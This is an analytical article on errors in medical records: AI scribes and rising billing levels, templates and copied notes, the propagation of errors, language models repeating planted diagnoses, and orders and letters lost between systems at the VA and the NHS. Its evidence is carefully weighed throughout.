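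The US Department of Justice accused UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, of doing this. The case began with a 2011 lawsuit by Benjamin Poehling, a former finance director at the company. According to the government, UnitedHealth had coders list the diagnoses they found in members' charts and then submitted those that doctors had not reported. When a doctor had reported a diagnosis that the coders did not find, the company left the code in place. The government put the overpayment at more than $2 billion.

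In March 2025 a special master, appointed by the court to assess the evidence, recommended a ruling for UnitedHealth. The government had relied on the fact that the company's coders did not find some diagnoses in patients' charts, but the special master concluded that this did not prove the codes unsupported. A coder can miss a diagnosis that is in the chart. A pattern in the data can justify suspicion of a whole programme, but showing that a particular code is false requires reading the patient's record.

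From 2027, CMS will generally ignore diagnoses that insurers add from chart reviews without linking them to a record of a specific visit, with an exception for people who switch insurers. Rajan explains that the exclusion will first affect the scores CMS calculates in mid-2027, after which CMS will correct the payments for January to June. CMS (2026) expects the exclusion and a ban on diagnoses from audio-only appointments to lower average payments by a combined 1.53%. The exclusion does not make insurers search for unsupported codes that doctors have already submitted.

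### Ambient scribes and billed work

An ambient scribe could raise billing without anyone intending it. If it writes down every problem that came up in a visit, the note supports a higher billing level and gives coders more diagnoses to find. Some products also suggest billing codes. Vendors advertise the increase in billing. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky cite a report from the vendor Abridge that billed physician work rose by 11% and risk-score diagnoses per visit rose by 14% at Riverside Health in Virginia. Another health system gained $1,004 per clinician per month, according to a Peterson Health Technology Institute report described in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026). Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

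Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of ambient scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose at all six. Trilliant gives the range as 12 to 20 percentage points, although its figures for the individual systems run from 13.5 to 19.5. At one system, the share rose from 60.5% to 80.0%. For established patients, the share rose by 7 to 12 points.

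This does not show that the scribes were responsible. Health systems adopted them at different times, mostly towards the end of the period, and Trilliant had no comparison group. The rules for choosing a level also changed in 2021, reducing the weight of the written history and examination. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that in physicians' offices generally, the share of established patients' visits at the second-highest level grew from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

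In Healthcare Innovation's interview *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, said the company sells data and analysis mainly to hospitals and health systems. These customers benefit if the rise in coding intensity turns out to be legitimate. Oakes thinks it probably is, but acknowledged that there was no hard evidence either way.

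The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that pay these bills, has the opposite interest. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed its members' claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

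Much of the argument relies on one diagnosis, anaemia from acute blood loss, in women giving birth. At hospitals where use of this code had grown by more than 30%, the share of maternity stays with the code rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion, a common treatment, rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the other hospitals, the share with the code rose only from 7.9% to 8.2%.

Part of the growth may have corrected undercoding, because the fast-growing hospitals started at about half the other hospitals' rate. But catching up does not explain why they finished 50% above the others. Wennberg and colleagues treat the transfusion rate as relatively flat, although it rose by half. Transfusions are also an imperfect test of the diagnosis, because doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron.

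One Blue Cross insurer audited charts from a hospital system where the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is much stronger evidence of false codes than any trend in claims, but it covers one extreme hospital system, and Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many cases the insurer audited. The audit also included only patients who had the code, so it could not find women whose anaemia was never coded. It was therefore also one-sided, this time in the insurer's favour.

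The spending estimates are weaker. Wennberg and colleagues estimated the cost of the change in hospital stays by comparing actual spending with what the insurers would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–23 level, so any increase in real illness counts as coding. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* gives a national total of about $2.3 billion that "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding, including $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that in September 2026 the association estimated the cost to its own member insurers at $942 million over two years.

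Wennberg and colleagues link AI to the rise in codes only by timing. Hospitals were announcing new AI tools while the codes rose, but the analysts did not compare hospitals that used the tools with those that did not. Even if AI caused the rise, the tool responsible may not have been an ambient scribe. Hospitals also buy programs that search finished charts for diagnoses that could be added to the bill, and these programs can easily find a low blood count.

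In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. They compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among colleagues who had no scribe at the time. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

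Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs (5.8%) and saw 0.80 more patients (2.8%) a week. If the extra visits were typical, they account for about half of the additional billed work, and higher billing per visit accounts for the rest. Holmgren and colleagues estimate the increase per visit at 0.04 RVUs after adjusting for the length of the visit and the patient's other illnesses, so longer appointments are not the obvious explanation.

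At $32 per unit, 0.04 RVUs is worth about $1.30. If neighbouring visit levels differ in price by $10 to $40, as Trilliant suggests, moving about 3% to 13% of visits up one level would produce the same increase. The whole effect was worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's rates, about a quarter of the gain in the Peterson report.

The physicians chose whether to use a scribe, and those who planned to see more patients may have been more eager to use one. UCSF also has a stake in the answer, because it provides the scribes and collects the extra revenue. UCSF says a donation for monitoring AI in clinical care paid for part of the research. Holmgren and colleagues do not claim to know whether the extra billing reflects more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

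### Why steady denials do not settle it

Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from physicians who adopted AI scribes as from other physicians. UCSF interprets this as a sign that the AI-generated notes met insurers' standards. But insurers usually decide from the claim, sometimes with the note, neither of which shows whether the note matches the conversation. If a scribe writes that the doctor adjusted a heart drug when she only mentioned it, the note supports the higher billing level and the insurer approves the claim.

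The number of denials also depends on how often insurers detect overcoding. Suppose an insurer denies 8% of claims for unrelated reasons, such as a missing authorisation, and detects one in 50 overcoded visits. If overcoding tripled from 5% to 15% of visits, the denial rate would rise only from 8.1% to 8.3%. Undercoding gives an insurer no reason to deny a claim, so denials cannot show whether the scribe corrected any undercoding.

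Insurers can also pay less for a visit without denying the claim. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky describe a Cigna policy, begun in October 2025, that lowers the billing level of many of the highest-level visits by one unless the documentation clearly supports the original. The UCSF data end six months before that policy began. A later rise in such reductions would not prove upcoding either. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers make these reductions automatically, without reading the records, and often reverse them on appeal.

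### Separating corrected undercoding from upcoding

Hospitals reply that fuller notes correct earlier undercoding. Busy doctors leave out long-standing illnesses and understate how complex their decisions were, and some bill at a lower level for fear of a fraud investigation. A scribe that writes everything down would bring the bill closer to the care given. The American Hospital Association, whose members receive the extra payments, adds that patients are older and sicker, and that simpler cases are now treated outside hospitals.

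As evidence, the association cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. But the index is an average of DRG weights, which depend on the codes, so either upcoding or sicker patients would raise it.

Upcoding can happen without intent. If several health systems use similar software that tends to overstate what happened in a visit, their bills will rise together even if nobody planned it. Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. That may be right, but it does not rule out unintentional upcoding.

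AI scribes do not always produce longer notes or more codes. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes written with a scribe were about 690 characters shorter after adjustment for differences between visits. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* found a depression-related code in 9% of visits with an ambient scribe, compared with 11% to 12% in three comparison groups. Fewer patients in the ambient group may have had depression, or the notes may have left it out.

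Claims data cannot settle the argument because average billing can rise by the same amount whether accuracy improves or worsens. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits.

| | One level too low | Correct | One level too high | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scribe | 200 | 750 | 50 | −0.15 |
| After, if it corrected undercoding | 100 | 850 | 50 | −0.05 |
| After, if it caused upcoding | 200 | 650 | 150 | −0.05 |

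The average bill rises by a tenth of a level whether the scribe corrected undercoding or caused upcoding. But the number of wrong bills falls from 250 to 150 in the first case and rises to 350 in the second. An audit of only high bills would miss the correction, and a search for lost revenue would miss the upcoding.

Blinded recoding against the consultation itself would tell them apart. Coders would listen to a random sample of recorded visits and assign a level and diagnoses to each, without seeing the note, the bill or whether the doctor had used a scribe. The researchers would then count the bills that were too high separately from those that were too low. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. These audits would find statements that the conversation does not support, but the coders would still have to work out whether those statements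 changed the bill.

A recording is an incomplete reference standard because it leaves out what the doctor saw but didn't mention and which test results she read beforehand, so the coders would also need the orders and results. Even if the coders made no mistakes, a study would need about 1,050 visits with a scribe and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overcoded visits from 5% to 8%. The clinic would also have to record visits by doctors who type their own notes, to measure how much undercoding there had been to correct.

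## Templates, default text and copied notes

Even doctors who write their own notes type only a small part of the text. The rest comes from templates, automatic imports and earlier notes. Words and data that were right for a typical patient or on an earlier day can be false in the new note, even if no one typed an error.

### Templates that assume a normal examination

A template is prepared text that a doctor adds to a note with a click or a short command. Somebody writes it once, with no particular patient in mind. The text for a physical examination usually describes a healthy person, with phrases such as "lungs clear to auscultation", meaning the doctor listened with a stethoscope and heard nothing abnormal. The doctor then changes whatever does not fit the patient.

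When a doctor skips an examination, a blank form is left with a gap, but a template with default text records a normal finding. Mr Hall's note would describe clear lungs unless his doctor replaced that phrase with a description of the crackles she heard. If she left the phrase in but mentioned the crackles in her assessment, a reader could notice the contradiction. But if she never looked in his ears, nothing in the chart would contradict the template's statement that they were normal.

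A doctor can make many such claims with one phrase. Doctors ask about symptoms one organ system at a time, a routine known as the review of systems, and many end that part of the note with "all other systems negative". Taken literally, the phrase means the doctor asked about every system on a standard list of 14. Payment rules encouraged such lists because, from 1995, CMS tied payment for visits to what the doctor documented. The 2021 change in billing rules weakened that incentive for office visits.

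A physician quoted by Medical Economics (2026) sent his wife to a surgeon about a navel hernia. The surgeon's note recorded a complete physical examination, including the breasts, but she told her husband that the surgeon had only asked her to lift her shirt. Other patients also report that their notes describe examinations that never took place, and AI scribes sometimes invent examinations too.

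### Imported lists and results

Templates can also fetch data from elsewhere in the record. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) describes templates in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) system that can insert the patient's past problems, current medicines, allergies, vital signs and recent test results. Importing data avoids typing errors, but it does not check whether the data are still correct.

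Suppose Mr Hall stopped taking a blood pressure tablet in the spring and nobody removed it from his medication list. The import puts the tablet under "current medications" in a note with today's date, as if the doctor had just confirmed it. Results can also go out of date while the doctor is writing. If the software imports results only when she opens the note at 8 a.m., a dangerously high potassium result that arrives at 11 will be missing from the note she signs at noon.

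False data are as easy to reuse as real data. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Physician's Falsification of VA Video Connect Blood Pressures* (2023) describes a doctor in Nevada who entered a blood pressure of 120/80 for 312 patients over two years and admitted routinely making up the figure for video visits. The doctor claimed that the template required a blood pressure, but inspectors confirmed that users could leave the field empty. The software sent each value to the vital-signs section of the record, where other clinicians look for trends. Inspectors reviewed 67 charts and found the doctor's 120/80 readings in three other clinicians' notes.

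The doctor's supervisors had noticed nothing, since 120/80 is an ordinary reading. The inspectors became suspicious only when they compared many patients' readings and found that 270 of the doctor's 330 readings in one year were identical. This was deliberate falsification, unlike an unedited default, but it would be just as hard to detect from a single chart.

### Copy-forward

Text that a doctor copies from an earlier note into a new one is specific to the patient and was often true when somebody first wrote it. But the new note has a new date and signature, so words such as "today" and "new" now refer to a different day.

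*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from an intensive care unit in Oregon. One note contained the sentence "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two imaging studies in the past 24 hours. According to another note, a measure of the patient's blood oxygen had improved "today" and the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. That text was also copied, and since it was first written, the oxygen measure had fallen and the team had restarted the drug.

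Doctors also copy whole examinations. ECRI's *Copy/Paste* (2015), a review of earlier research by a patient-safety organisation, describes a VA study that found at least one copied examination in 25% of patients' charts. On average, the copy was made 128 days after the original, and 4.2% of authors did more than 80% of this copying. An examination copied from four months ago is harder to recognise as stale than template text because it contains real details about the patient.

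### How much text clinicians reuse

Wang and colleagues analysed 23,630 progress notes (regular updates on hospital patients) written by 460 clinicians. In a typical note, clinicians had typed only 18% of the text, while 46% was copied and 36% imported, according to ECRI (2017). Outpatient notes rely more on templates. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) found that in 2018 templates supplied 55.9% of the text at an Oregon medical centre, copying 14.7% and typing 29.4%.

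The largest study, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022), searched 104 million notes containing nearly all the text at Penn Medicine, a Pennsylvania health system. It counted a word as duplicated if the word belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of all text was duplicated, and 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a different author's note, though some of that may have come from shared templates. The method missed paraphrases, so it probably underestimates how much information people repeated.

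The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because the collection began in January 2015 and text copied from a 2014 note would have looked new. Rule and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each note only with the same author's previous note on the patient. They found a smaller rise in the median overlap, from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018.

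None of these percentages is an error rate, because some facts, such as a penicillin allergy or an operation in 1998, should appear in the same form every time. Clinicians also usually change a note after copying it. In a VA study described in ECRI's review, 372 of 1,891 hospital notes contained copied material, but only six were unchanged copies of an earlier note. A study at a children's hospital found 27 X-ray and scan requests with a patient history repeated unchanged for three days. After checking the charts, the researchers judged 11 of the histories inappropriate and the other 16 acceptable.

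Estimating the error rate requires checking the copied statements. Grattan and colleagues checked those in 173 notes by junior doctors in intensive care. A reviewer compared the copied text with drug records, orders, imaging reports and specialists' advice from the 24 hours before the author finished the note. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Of the errors, 61% were omissions, 28% were statements that conflicted with what the staff had done, and 11% were outdated statements.

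That is roughly one false or outdated statement per note, plus about two omissions. The omission count may be too high, because the reviewer could not see the typed and templated text, and a drug missing from the copied text could have been in the typed text. For the same reason, the study cannot show that copied text is less accurate than typed text. Notes with more copied text did have more outdated statements, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is perfect). They did not have more false statements or omissions.

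### Comparing notes with what happened

Reviewers can find stale text by reading charts, but they can't tell from a chart whether a doctor examined a patient's ears. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* tested this by having observers watch 180 emergency visits. The researchers told the nine physicians, all still in training, that the study was about how they took histories and performed examinations, so that they wouldn't document more carefully than usual. The observers, mostly undergraduates who had passed a test on video examinations, marked each step of the examination on a checklist, and audio recorders captured the physicians' questions. The researchers then extracted the claims in each note without seeing the observers' data.

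The notes listed a median of 14 organ systems in the review of systems, but the recordings confirmed a median of five. In total, the recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems (38.5%). Much of the gap came from the phrase "all other systems negative", which physicians used in 97 of 177 notes. The researchers counted this phrase as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they ignored it, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%, so the recordings still didn't confirm nearly half of the systems that physicians had listed individually.

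For the physical examination, the researchers counted only statements that implied a visible action. Lungs clear "to auscultation" counted because an observer can see a physician using a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not. Observers confirmed the examination of 760 of 1,429 body systems, or 53.2%.

Unsupported examinations were most common in parts of the body unrelated to the complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region were unsupported, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. This pattern would arise if physicians examined the relevant region and left the template's text unchanged for the rest. But the researchers could not separate the effect of templates from other causes, such as delays in writing the note.

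An unconfirmed finding may still be true, since most people with stomach pain have normal ears, but the claim that somebody looked is false. Default text of this kind is therefore usually harmless, and it misleads a later doctor most when the unexamined organ was abnormal.

The true rate of unsupported statements could be higher than the study suggests, because the researchers gave physicians the benefit of the doubt when a symptom could belong to several systems. It could also be lower, because observers may have missed subtle steps or brief returns to the bedside, and supervising doctors could add their own findings to the final note. All nine physicians came from one training programme. Human scribes helped with nearly all the notes at one of the two hospitals, but the confirmed share of examinations was almost the same with a scribe (53.6%) as without one (52.8%).

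Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, used actors instead of observers. Posing as ordinary patients, the actors visited 36 VA physicians and secretly recorded the consultations. Compared with the recordings, 105 notes included 181 findings that had not taken place and left out 455 that had. That is about 1.7 invented and 4.3 missing findings per note, and 90% of the notes had at least one error. These error counts are not shares of all the statements in the notes, so they cannot be compared directly with the 38.5% and 53.2% from the emergency departments.

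The researchers also used the recordings to work out what each visit should have cost. The note supported a higher billing level than the recording in 21 visits and a lower one in four. As a result, 40 notes supported a level 4 visit, but only 23 recordings did. Overstated notes were therefore distorting bills before ambient scribes existed. Weiner, Wang and colleagues caution that 36 physicians from a single health system are too few to estimate rates for medicine as a whole.

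The later VA study by Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues used real patients, and both they and their clinicians knew they were being recorded. In 49 primary care visits with 11 clinicians, nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but could not. The researchers consider templates a likely cause, though they did not test this. A transcript also cannot confirm anything the clinician did in silence.

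### How long a wrong statement lasts

Copying can turn one mistake into many. Suppose a wrong statement enters a note and survives into each following note with probability q. The first note certainly contains it, the second contains it with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. The average number of notes that contain it is

1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1/(1 − q).

If authors carry the statement forward 90% of the time, q is 0.9 and the error appears in ten notes on average, the original and nine later ones. A small change in q has a large effect:

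| Chance of surviving into the next note (q) | Average number of notes with the error | Chance that it is still there ten notes later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 60% |

These averages assume an endless series of notes. At q = 0.9, the error would appear in an average of 4.1 notes during a hospital stay with five notes. The average is closer to the full figure for long stays and chronic illnesses.

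In this model, notes can contain many errors even when authors rarely make new ones. If a new error enters one note in ten and q is 0.9, each error lasts 10 notes on average, so the average note in a long series contains 0.1 × 10 = 1 error. An auditor who samples notes will count the same mistake repeatedly and get a much higher total than one who traces each mistake to its origin.

In practice, q differs between errors. A reader will soon remove an absurd statement, but a plausible one may stay for years. Suppose half of all errors have a q of 0.5 and the other half 0.99. Each error then appears in 51 notes on average, whereas using the average q of 0.745 for all of them would give only about four. The errors that readers rarely recognise therefore account for most of the wrong notes. The duplication studies do not provide a value for q, because they measured how much text people repeated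 and did not track individual errors.

Correcting the original does not correct its copies. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that an error can spread through a record until there are too many copies to correct. Even a deliberate clean-up can miss some. After the blood pressure case in Nevada, hospital leaders attested that staff had reviewed and amended all the false readings from the doctor's video visits, but inspectors checked 100 patients' records and found that some had not been.

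### Why repetition looks like confirmation

A statement that appears in several notes looks more reliable than one that appears once, and it is more reliable if each author asked the patient independently. Suppose 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin, and a doctor who asks about it records the allergy for 90% of those who have it and, by mistake, for 5% of those who don't. If one note lists the allergy, the chance that the patient has it is 67%. If three doctors asked independently and all recorded it, the chance is 99.8%. But if the second and third doctors copied the first doctor's note, the chance is still 67%.

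The reader often can't tell these cases apart, because each copy has its own date and may have a different signature. Nearly half of the duplicated text at Penn Medicine came from another author's note, so it can easily seem that several people independently confirmed a wrong statement.

Copying also removes the contradictions that let auditors find errors. If three colleagues copy the sentence that no longer gives the year of Mr Hall's heart attack, a coder will find four matching notes and no conflict to raise with the doctors.

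### The case for copying, and the evidence of harm

Steinkamp and colleagues argue that copying is a rational response to the way record systems organise information. The software requires a new document for every visit and every author, so clinicians must either copy information that is still important into the latest note or leave it scattered among old ones. At Penn Medicine, the average telephone note contained only 42 words of new text, so a reader would need about 12 of them to find 500 new words. A single admission note, the long note doctors write when a patient enters hospital, contained about 800 new words. A ban on copying could leave doctors searching through hundreds of short notes and missing something. The researchers propose a shared document that clinicians edit in place, with a history of the changes.

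The evidence is mixed on whether copying saves time, which is the other main argument for it. Grattan and colleagues cite research from outpatient clinics in which copying did not help clinicians finish their notes sooner and was sometimes associated with later completion or more work after hours. Clinicians who are already behind may copy more, so these findings do not prove that copying wastes time.

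Evidence that copying harms patients is also weak. Grattan and colleagues cite studies that associate heavy duplication with readmissions and hospital-acquired infections. But sicker patients stay longer and collect more notes, and Steinkamp and colleagues found more duplication in larger records, so the association could exist even if copying did no harm. One study found that restricting copying reduced readmissions, which is more direct evidence, though Grattan and colleagues note that bans have not curbed the practice for long.

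Few studies have looked for harm from individual errors. Grattan and colleagues did not assess whether the 521 errors affected anyone's care, and Rule and colleagues did not link long or repetitive notes to patients' outcomes. In Nevada, inspectors found no harm in the 67 charts they reviewed. The VA inspectors did find a patient who had an adverse outcome in an earlier Kentucky case, which also involved invented blood pressures.

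### When language models read AI-written notes

Language models now read records as well as write them, so one model's draft can become the source for another model's summary. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how this affects later summaries. They had seven models summarise each of 300 hospital admissions that predate language models, first from the original notes and then from the same notes with extra text inserted. The extra text was an AI summary of the preceding notes, text copied from those notes, or template filler, all of the same length and in the same positions.

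Adding copied text or filler to the record made little difference to later summaries, but adding AI summaries made them slightly worse. When the inserted text made up half of the record, another language model graded the accuracy of the main model's summaries 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied snippets. That difference was about half the variation between repeated summaries of the same record. In all seven models, the summaries became less similar to the clinician's own.

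AI summaries led the next model to write more, including more statements absent from the clinician's summary. The wording of the AI text was not the cause, since later summaries stayed about the same when a model rephrased the copied notes without changing their content. Some of the added statements may have been true details that the clinician had chosen to leave out, because the share that contradicted the clinician's summary barely changed.

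The second experiment is closer to a silent semantic error. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite one passage in each record and add a diagnosis, worded as a possibility, that appeared nowhere else in the record. The comparison record had the same rewritten passage without the diagnosis. The main model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, included the added diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for conditions that often accompany the main illness and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that rarely do. The two models that summarized the original records most accurately included the added diagnosis most often.

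The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility rather than stating it as fact. Standard measures of summary quality hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would have missed the problem.

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. The team had chosen equal numbers of cases with and without carry-over, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often unsupported diagnoses reach the summary.

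Liu and colleagues did not test whether the models would repeat a human author's doubtful diagnosis just as often. They also used relatively small models run on their own computers, and followed the text through only one further summary. Their carry-over rates therefore do not measure q for a chain of AI-written notes, where q could rise as the diagnosis appears in more of the notes that the next model reads.

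## Orders, letters and data lost or misread between systems

Orders, letters and drug lists can fail to reach the person who needs them. If an order for a scan gets lost between two systems, it becomes a silent semantic error, because the chart still shows that the doctor ordered the scan and anyone who reads it will assume that somebody is arranging it.

### The unknown queue

On 24 October 2020, the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, became the first VA hospital to switch to a new record system made by Cerner. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) reports that many orders placed in the new system did not reach the departments that should have acted on them. To order a test or appointment, a clinician had to choose a location from a drop-down list, which included locations that Cerner had not linked to that type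 of order. If the clinician chose one of those, the software accepted the signature and showed the order as successfully placed, but sent it to a list called the unknown queue, which clinicians did not know existed. VA's old system would have alerted the clinician and refused the signature.

Patients were the first to notice the lost orders. Within four days of the switch, some asked a radiology technician about scans that nobody had scheduled, and the technician reported the problem to Cerner. The next day, Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 lost orders from the hospital's manual transfer of radiology orders out of the old system. By June 2021, the software had failed to deliver 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 others, including orders for follow-up appointments, heart tracings and referrals.

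Cerner had known about the queue for years. Customers had discussed problems with it on the company's help forum since 2014, and Cerner managers told the inspectors that every customer has one. VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, said that Cerner and VA staff had discussed the queue in 2020, before the switch. But the VA leader who Cerner said had approved the queue told the inspectors they had not known about it at the time. Both accounts could be true if the queue came up in a meeting and nobody explained that hospital staff would have to check it every day.

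In June 2021, VA began a clinical review of 1,286 of the orders. The reviewers classified 149 adverse events, 2 of them major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. One major case involved a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. A psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks, but the order went to the unknown queue and nobody scheduled it. Six weeks after the first visit, the patient called a crisis line from a park with a plan to use a razor, and was admitted to a psychiatric ward. Another patient, with uncontrolled diabetes, waited 14 months for treatment and education, until the doctor ordered the appointment again.

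The 149 events amount to about 12% of the reviewed orders. That rate may not hold for all 11,043 lost orders, most of which were for radiology, because the reviewed orders may not have been typical. VA defines minor harm as involving no injury, extended stay or higher level of care, so most of the 149 events were less serious than the word "harm" suggests. Remy also disputed the number of lost orders, arguing that clinicians had created the radiology orders by mistake for walk-in patients. Excluding those would leave 2,512. The inspectors kept the radiology orders in the count because staff still had to deal with each one.

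Hospital staff could not open the queue, so a Cerner employee sent them a daily report, and the staff cancelled and re-entered each order with a valid location. The clinical review took about 456 hours, and a hospital leader estimated that local staff spent another 597 hours reviewing the orders and carrying them out. That comes to about 49 minutes for each of the 1,286 orders. Monitoring the queue took a further 165 hours between November 2021 and early May 2022.

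Cerner removed the unlinked locations from the list in September 2021, 11 months after the first report of lost orders, and added an alert for clinicians in February 2022. Orders still reached the queue. On 23 June 2022, the head of VA's record programme told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had checked that morning and found 522. VA may have been judging the repair by Mann-Grandstaff alone, the hospital with the most practice at clearing its queue, since Remy later gave 28 as that hospital's average for May. The inspectors had counted orders at six medical centres.

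Case (2022), in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, told Congress that hundreds of orders were still in the queue in July 2022 and that Cerner's leaders had acknowledged that more software changes were needed. The VA Office of Inspector General had recommended that VA review why Cerner failed to tell VA about the queue, and in September 2022 it closed that recommendation as not implemented. In February 2023, it closed a second recommendation, to evaluate the queue and how staff managed it, as implemented.

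Remy defended the queue as a safety net, and VA hospital leaders in the region wanted to keep it once they knew how to use it. Holding undeliverable orders is better than discarding them, but it protects patients only if someone knows where the orders are and looks at them.

### Letters that nobody forwarded

Paper letters can get lost in the same way. In England, hospitals sometimes write to the wrong general practitioner (GP), for example because the patient has changed practice. The GP used to forward such letters to a regional support office, where staff looked up the right practice and sent them on. In three regions, the National Health Service (NHS) paid NHS Shared Business Services (NHS SBS), a company almost half owned by the Department of Health, to do this. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that NHS SBS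 had accumulated 709,000 unprocessed items, including test results, changes to patients' medicines and child protection notes.

This backlog, unlike the unknown queue, was well known to the people who worked near it. NHS SBS inherited 8,146 items in 2011 and recorded the backlog's growth in its monthly reports that year and the next. In January 2014 an internal review counted about 205,000 items and warned of the risk to patients. The company stored them in a room labelled "clinical notes" until a general manager removed the label because "you don't want to advertise what's in that room". NHS SBS told the auditors that an unlabelled door helped keep the documents secure.

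In June 2015, an administrator estimated that one region alone had 351,500 items, and sent three emails about them to senior staff over the next seven weeks. In August, the administrator warned that colleagues had begun to destroy some of the backlog. The company confirmed that it had destroyed 35 sacks of records under a rule for patients who had been dead for ten years, but the National Audit Office could not establish whether the sacks contained undelivered letters. The chief executive did not hear the results of an internal investigation until March 2016. The company then told NHS England, which oversaw the contracts.

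Those contracts set targets for other tasks, such as registering patients with a GP, but none for redirecting letters. Staff regarded the work as "just filing". To protect patients' privacy, managers had told some of them to read only enough of each letter to find the right address, so they had little chance of noticing an urgent one.

NHS SBS estimated that it redirected 700,000 items a year, but it never logged what came in, so it could not work out how many were missing. It also could not give NHS England an inventory of its archives, where a search found another 272 boxes. The company's auditor was reasonably confident that the search had found everything, but NHS England's auditor would not give that assurance. When NHS England checked the envelopes that NHS SBS had prepared to return letters to each practice, it found letters for other practices in some of them and had to re-sort all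 the low-priority items.

By the end of May 2017, the clinical review had found 1,788 cases of potential harm and had confirmed none. But investigators were still working on those cases, and GPs had not yet reported on 175,000 of the lower-priority items, so it was too early to conclude that the delays had harmed nobody.

NHS England had meanwhile made a second backlog possible. In May 2015 it told GPs to return misdirected letters to the sender, and it left redirection out of its contract with Capita, the company that took over the support offices. Some GPs kept posting letters to the offices anyway. As Capita closed offices, it listed the letters as "clinical notes" and put them in storage, and nobody recognised them as undelivered. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into clinical correspondence handling in the NHS* (2018) reports that NHS England found about 373,000 items, and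 that another 5,000 to 10,000 were still arriving each month. NHS England's review had found no actual harm by early 2018 but was not finished. During the clean-up, somebody sent child protection notes about three children without the practice's name in the address, and the package went to a supermarket with the same postcode.

### Data that arrived with the wrong meaning

A message can also arrive on time but be wrong. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The software company TPP built a QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, a record system for GPs, which could fill in the calculator from the patient's record. QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of codes for medical conditions, so the software had to translate one into the other. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's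 explanation that some codes were missing from the calculator before TPP installed it, and that mistakes in the translation made the problem worse.

According to an NHS England letter to GPs, published in Pulse's *In full*, QRISK2 scores in SystmOne could have been wrong since 2009. GPs got the right score if they cleared the form and typed in the details themselves, or if they used QRISK2 online. The formula was therefore sound, and the errors came from how SystmOne supplied it with data.

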